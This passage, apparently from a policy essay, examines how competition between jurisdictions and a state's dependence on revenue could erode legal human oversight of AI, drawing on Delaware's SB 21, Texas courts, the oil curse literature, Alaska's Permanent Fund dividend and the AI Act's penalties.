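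Moving to Texas doesn't guarantee a company friendly judges. In November 2026, Texas voters replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the state's business courts, and elected a governor who will choose the business court judges in 2028. Probably few of them were voting with shareholder lawsuits in mind. In his Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), Justin Fox expects the results to strengthen Delaware. But Senate Bill 29 remains law, and the party that passed it still controls the state senate.

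### Delaware weakens its own rules

Delaware responded to the departures by changing the law for the companies that had stayed. In March 2025, its governor signed Senate Bill 21, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). The bill's sponsors argued that shareholders would not benefit from Delaware's protections if companies felt forced to leave, according to the Delaware Senate Democrats' *Bipartisan legislation filed to promote clarity and balance in Delaware's corporate laws* (2025). The state also had money at stake. Fox reports that fees from companies and partnerships supplied 26.6 percent of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026.

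The bill mainly concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, such as selling another of his businesses to the company. Previously, the controller could avoid close review by a judge only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved. Now either approval is enough, unless he is buying out the other shareholders. For example, if a founder had his listed company buy computing power from an AI business he owns, the approval of two independent directors could protect the deal from close review.

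The bill also limits which internal records shareholders can inspect, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A shareholder who wanted to know what managers told an AI system to do would normally see only what reached the directors.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, argued that the bill unlawfully took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument in February 2026. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and that legislators may change the standard by which it judges them. The justices also let the new standard apply to deals made before the bill, except where a lawsuit was pending by February 17, 2025. They doubted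 that shareholders had a vested right to the old remedies.

A company's mission still has some protection if it is written into the charter. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) notes that shareholders can still seek a court order against a deal whose approval breached the charter. They may have to post a bond first, and the company may complete the deal before they reach a judge.

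The threat of companies leaving changed the law for every company that stayed, so shareholders can lose a protection even if their own company never considers moving. Counting only the companies that left therefore understates the effect of competition between states.

### What a 5 percent handicap does

Kulveit and colleagues object that costly safeguards encourage evasion, and this applies to countries as well as companies. Countries that give up AI's benefits to preserve human influence may fall behind those where people have less say.

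Suppose the shrinking firm and a rival each sell 600 million euros of the same service a year, and each spends 540 million to provide it. The firm adds human oversight that raises its costs by 5 percent, and the rival does not. The rival then cuts its prices by 5 percent, and the firm has to match the cut to keep its customers.

| Million euros a year | Firm with oversight | Rival without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
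| Costs | 567 | 540 |
| Profit at the old price | 33 | 60 |
| Profit after the price cut | 3 | 30 |

The extra cost takes almost half the firm's profit at the old price and nearly all of it after the price cut. The rival also has 27 million euros more each year to spend on better AI or on buying its competitor. The firm's disadvantage grows if AI makes everything else cheaper. If other costs fell by half while the reviewers cost the same, oversight would add 10 percent to costs instead of 5.

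The calculation assumes oversight neither saves nor earns the firm money. If reviewers prevented mistakes that would have cost the firm 27 million euros, or if customers paid about 4.5 percent more for a reviewed service, the firm would lose nothing. The objection applies to oversight that protects people whose losses don't cost the firm anything.

A law that binds both firms removes the rival's advantage. If they pass on the whole cost, customers pay about 4.5 percent more. But each firm could still save 27 million euros by cheating, for example by keeping a few reviewers to sign whatever the AI produces. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaching its oversight duty is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which here means 18 million. A firm that paid it every year would still come out ahead. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten each year, the fine would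 have to exceed 270 million euros to make cheating unprofitable. The power to order a firm to stop using the system is therefore a much stronger threat than the fine.

Volkswagen evaded limits on diesel emissions that its competitors also had to meet. It installed software that recognised an official test and cleaned the exhaust only then. Companies can also influence the rules themselves. Bruner, in *Corporate Governance Reform and the Sustainability Imperative* (2022), notes that even scholars who want corporate law to serve shareholders alone concede that large corporations can neutralise outside regulation.

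Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps. That seems right for voluntary limits in a competitive market, but how long legal limits last depends on whether a government remains able and willing to enforce them.

### When the state needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, which have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, could also come to depend on them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and software did most of the administration, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Using the state to correct the economy would then mean relying on another institution that had less need of people. Redistribution could make the problem worse, because people who lived on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work.

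Delaware's corporate law is a mild example of how dependence on company revenue affects the way a state governs. The state protects a quarter of its income by keeping companies content. Its residents have little reason to object, since most shareholders in Delaware companies live elsewhere.

Countries that depend on oil are a harder test, because their governments can raise money without taxing their people much. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation". Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

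Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed each country over a long period and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Comparing different countries instead, such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark, can mislead because they differed in many ways before anyone found oil.

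*The big oil change* (2014), by Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800. It found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy. In the 1970s many developing countries took over their oil industries, so money that had gone to foreign companies began to reach the countries' rulers. Lall, who used a statistical method to fill gaps in the data, also found the effect only after the takeovers.

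*Declining Oil Production* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined the reverse process in 36 countries whose output had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Falling production could also weaken a government by causing an economic crisis, so the renewed need for taxes may explain only part of the change.

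Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) counts it and Botswana among the successes of resource-rich countries. Norway already had competitive elections, independent courts and a professional civil service, and its parliament decides how much oil money the government may spend. Masi and colleagues (2024) also find that institutions matter for taxation. Income from resources such as oil weakens a state's ability to raise other revenue, except where institutions constrain the executive.

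On balance, the evidence supports Kulveit and colleagues, but less strongly than their argument requires. It mostly shows that dictatorships survive longer, not that established democracies collapse. It also suggests that the outcome depends on who receives the money and when. A country that builds strong courts and a strong parliament before AI revenue arrives has a better chance than one that tries afterwards.

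Norway is only a partial test of the AI case, however, because Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and staff the police and the army. Even the most repressive oil state needs soldiers, who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that automated its security forces as well as its economy would not face that constraint.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska shares its oil wealth directly with residents. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund whose principal the legislature may not spend. An ordinary statute provides for the annual dividend to residents, which the state first paid in 1982, and sets the formula for its amount.

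Alaskans have strongly defended their dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But when oil prices collapsed and left a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the statute required the full payment. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut. The constitution requires the legislature to approve spending every year and lets the governor veto it. The court held that the 1976 amendment created no exception for dividends, so the formula did not legally bind the state to pay the full amount. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature kept approving less.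 The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have produced.

Voters have kept governors and legislatures from abolishing the dividend. But politicians have reduced it whenever they needed the money, while the principal, which the constitution protects by name, has stayed in the fund. Any plan to pay citizens a share of AI profits would also face the choice of whether to give the payment constitutional protection. If the constitution fixed the amount and let residents sue for it, the payment would be far more secure, but the government would have less room to respond to a real emergency.

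### Rules that follow the customer

A law can give companies less reason to move by applying wherever they sell. The AI Act already covers foreign providers that put AI systems on the EU market. In the two-firm example, the rival could move its legal home anywhere and still have to pay for oversight of its European sales. It would leave the European market only if complying cost more than those sales earned. Governments with large markets can therefore demand more than those with small ones, but both lose this power if customers in their markets lose their incomes. Voters also have to keep supporting a rule that makes services slightly more expensive.

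Stock exchanges could make human oversight a condition of listing, but they compete for companies too. The Texas Stock Exchange began trading in July 2026, and by November nearly a dozen companies had left Wall Street for it, according to KTRH's *Will Ya'll Street Remain Competitive After Democratic Gov. Gina Hinojosa Takes Over?* (2026). Congress avoided this problem in 2002 by making every American exchange require independent audit committees. It could make them require human oversight of AI as well if voters elected a majority willing to pass the law, though the law wouldn't cover unlisted companies.

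Governments can also set conditions for their suppliers, often without new legislation, which makes the conditions easy to remove. A 1965 presidential order barred American federal contractors from discriminating in employment, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government can even use its contracts to weaken safeguards, as the Department of War tried to do when Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of Claude. Contract conditions need voters' support at every election because the next president can quickly reverse them.

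### Rights that are harder to remove

A constitutional protection needs broad support to be adopted, and afterwards enough to defeat repeal. Alaska's experience suggests that the text should name who holds the right and what a court can order. The clause Rutledge relied on did neither, since it protected a court's jurisdiction and did not mention shareholders.

Requiring a large majority is not enough by itself to protect these duties. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 needed the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house, and it passed because politicians in both parties wanted to keep companies in the state. Delaware is also the only American state that can amend its constitution without asking voters. In other states, voters can reject an amendment, provided they notice what it would do. Entrenching a specific method of oversight would be risky, since a duty to have humans read every claim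 could become harmful if AI auditors proved better. A right to a correct decision and a remedy would hold up better as technology changes.

An independent enforcer can act when individual customers don't know that anything is wrong. But an agency that needs a new budget every year is as vulnerable to cuts as Alaska's dividend, and one that depends on fees from companies that are free to leave has the same incentive as Delaware to please them. Funding the agency through a compulsory levy on everyone who sells in the market avoids both problems. Voters would still have to elect legislators who leave the levy alone and appoint capable people to run the agency.

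Giving beneficiaries standing to sue requires the least ongoing support from voters, since one customer can sue even if the majority has lost interest. That customer still needs a court that will hear the case and a way to pay a lawyer. Since 2023, EU countries have had to let approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, including under the AI Act, which spreads the cost over thousands of customers. But legislatures can also take standing away or let companies do so, as Texas did with small shareholders.

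International agreement is the most direct way to deal with companies and countries that gain from weaker rules. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to tax large multinationals at 15 percent or more. If a company's home country collects less, other countries can collect the difference, so moving to a tax haven saves little. Governments could treat oversight similarly, by charging the rival 27 million euros when it sells services produced without human review. They would need to agree on what counts as review, be able to inspect it abroad, and keep the largest countries in the agreement. In January 2026, after American threats of retaliation, the participants in the tax agreement exempted US-based companies from most of its cross-border rules. Voters in one country can't prevent such an exemption, so an agreement on AI would need public support in several powerful countries at once, including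 those whose companies stand to lose most.
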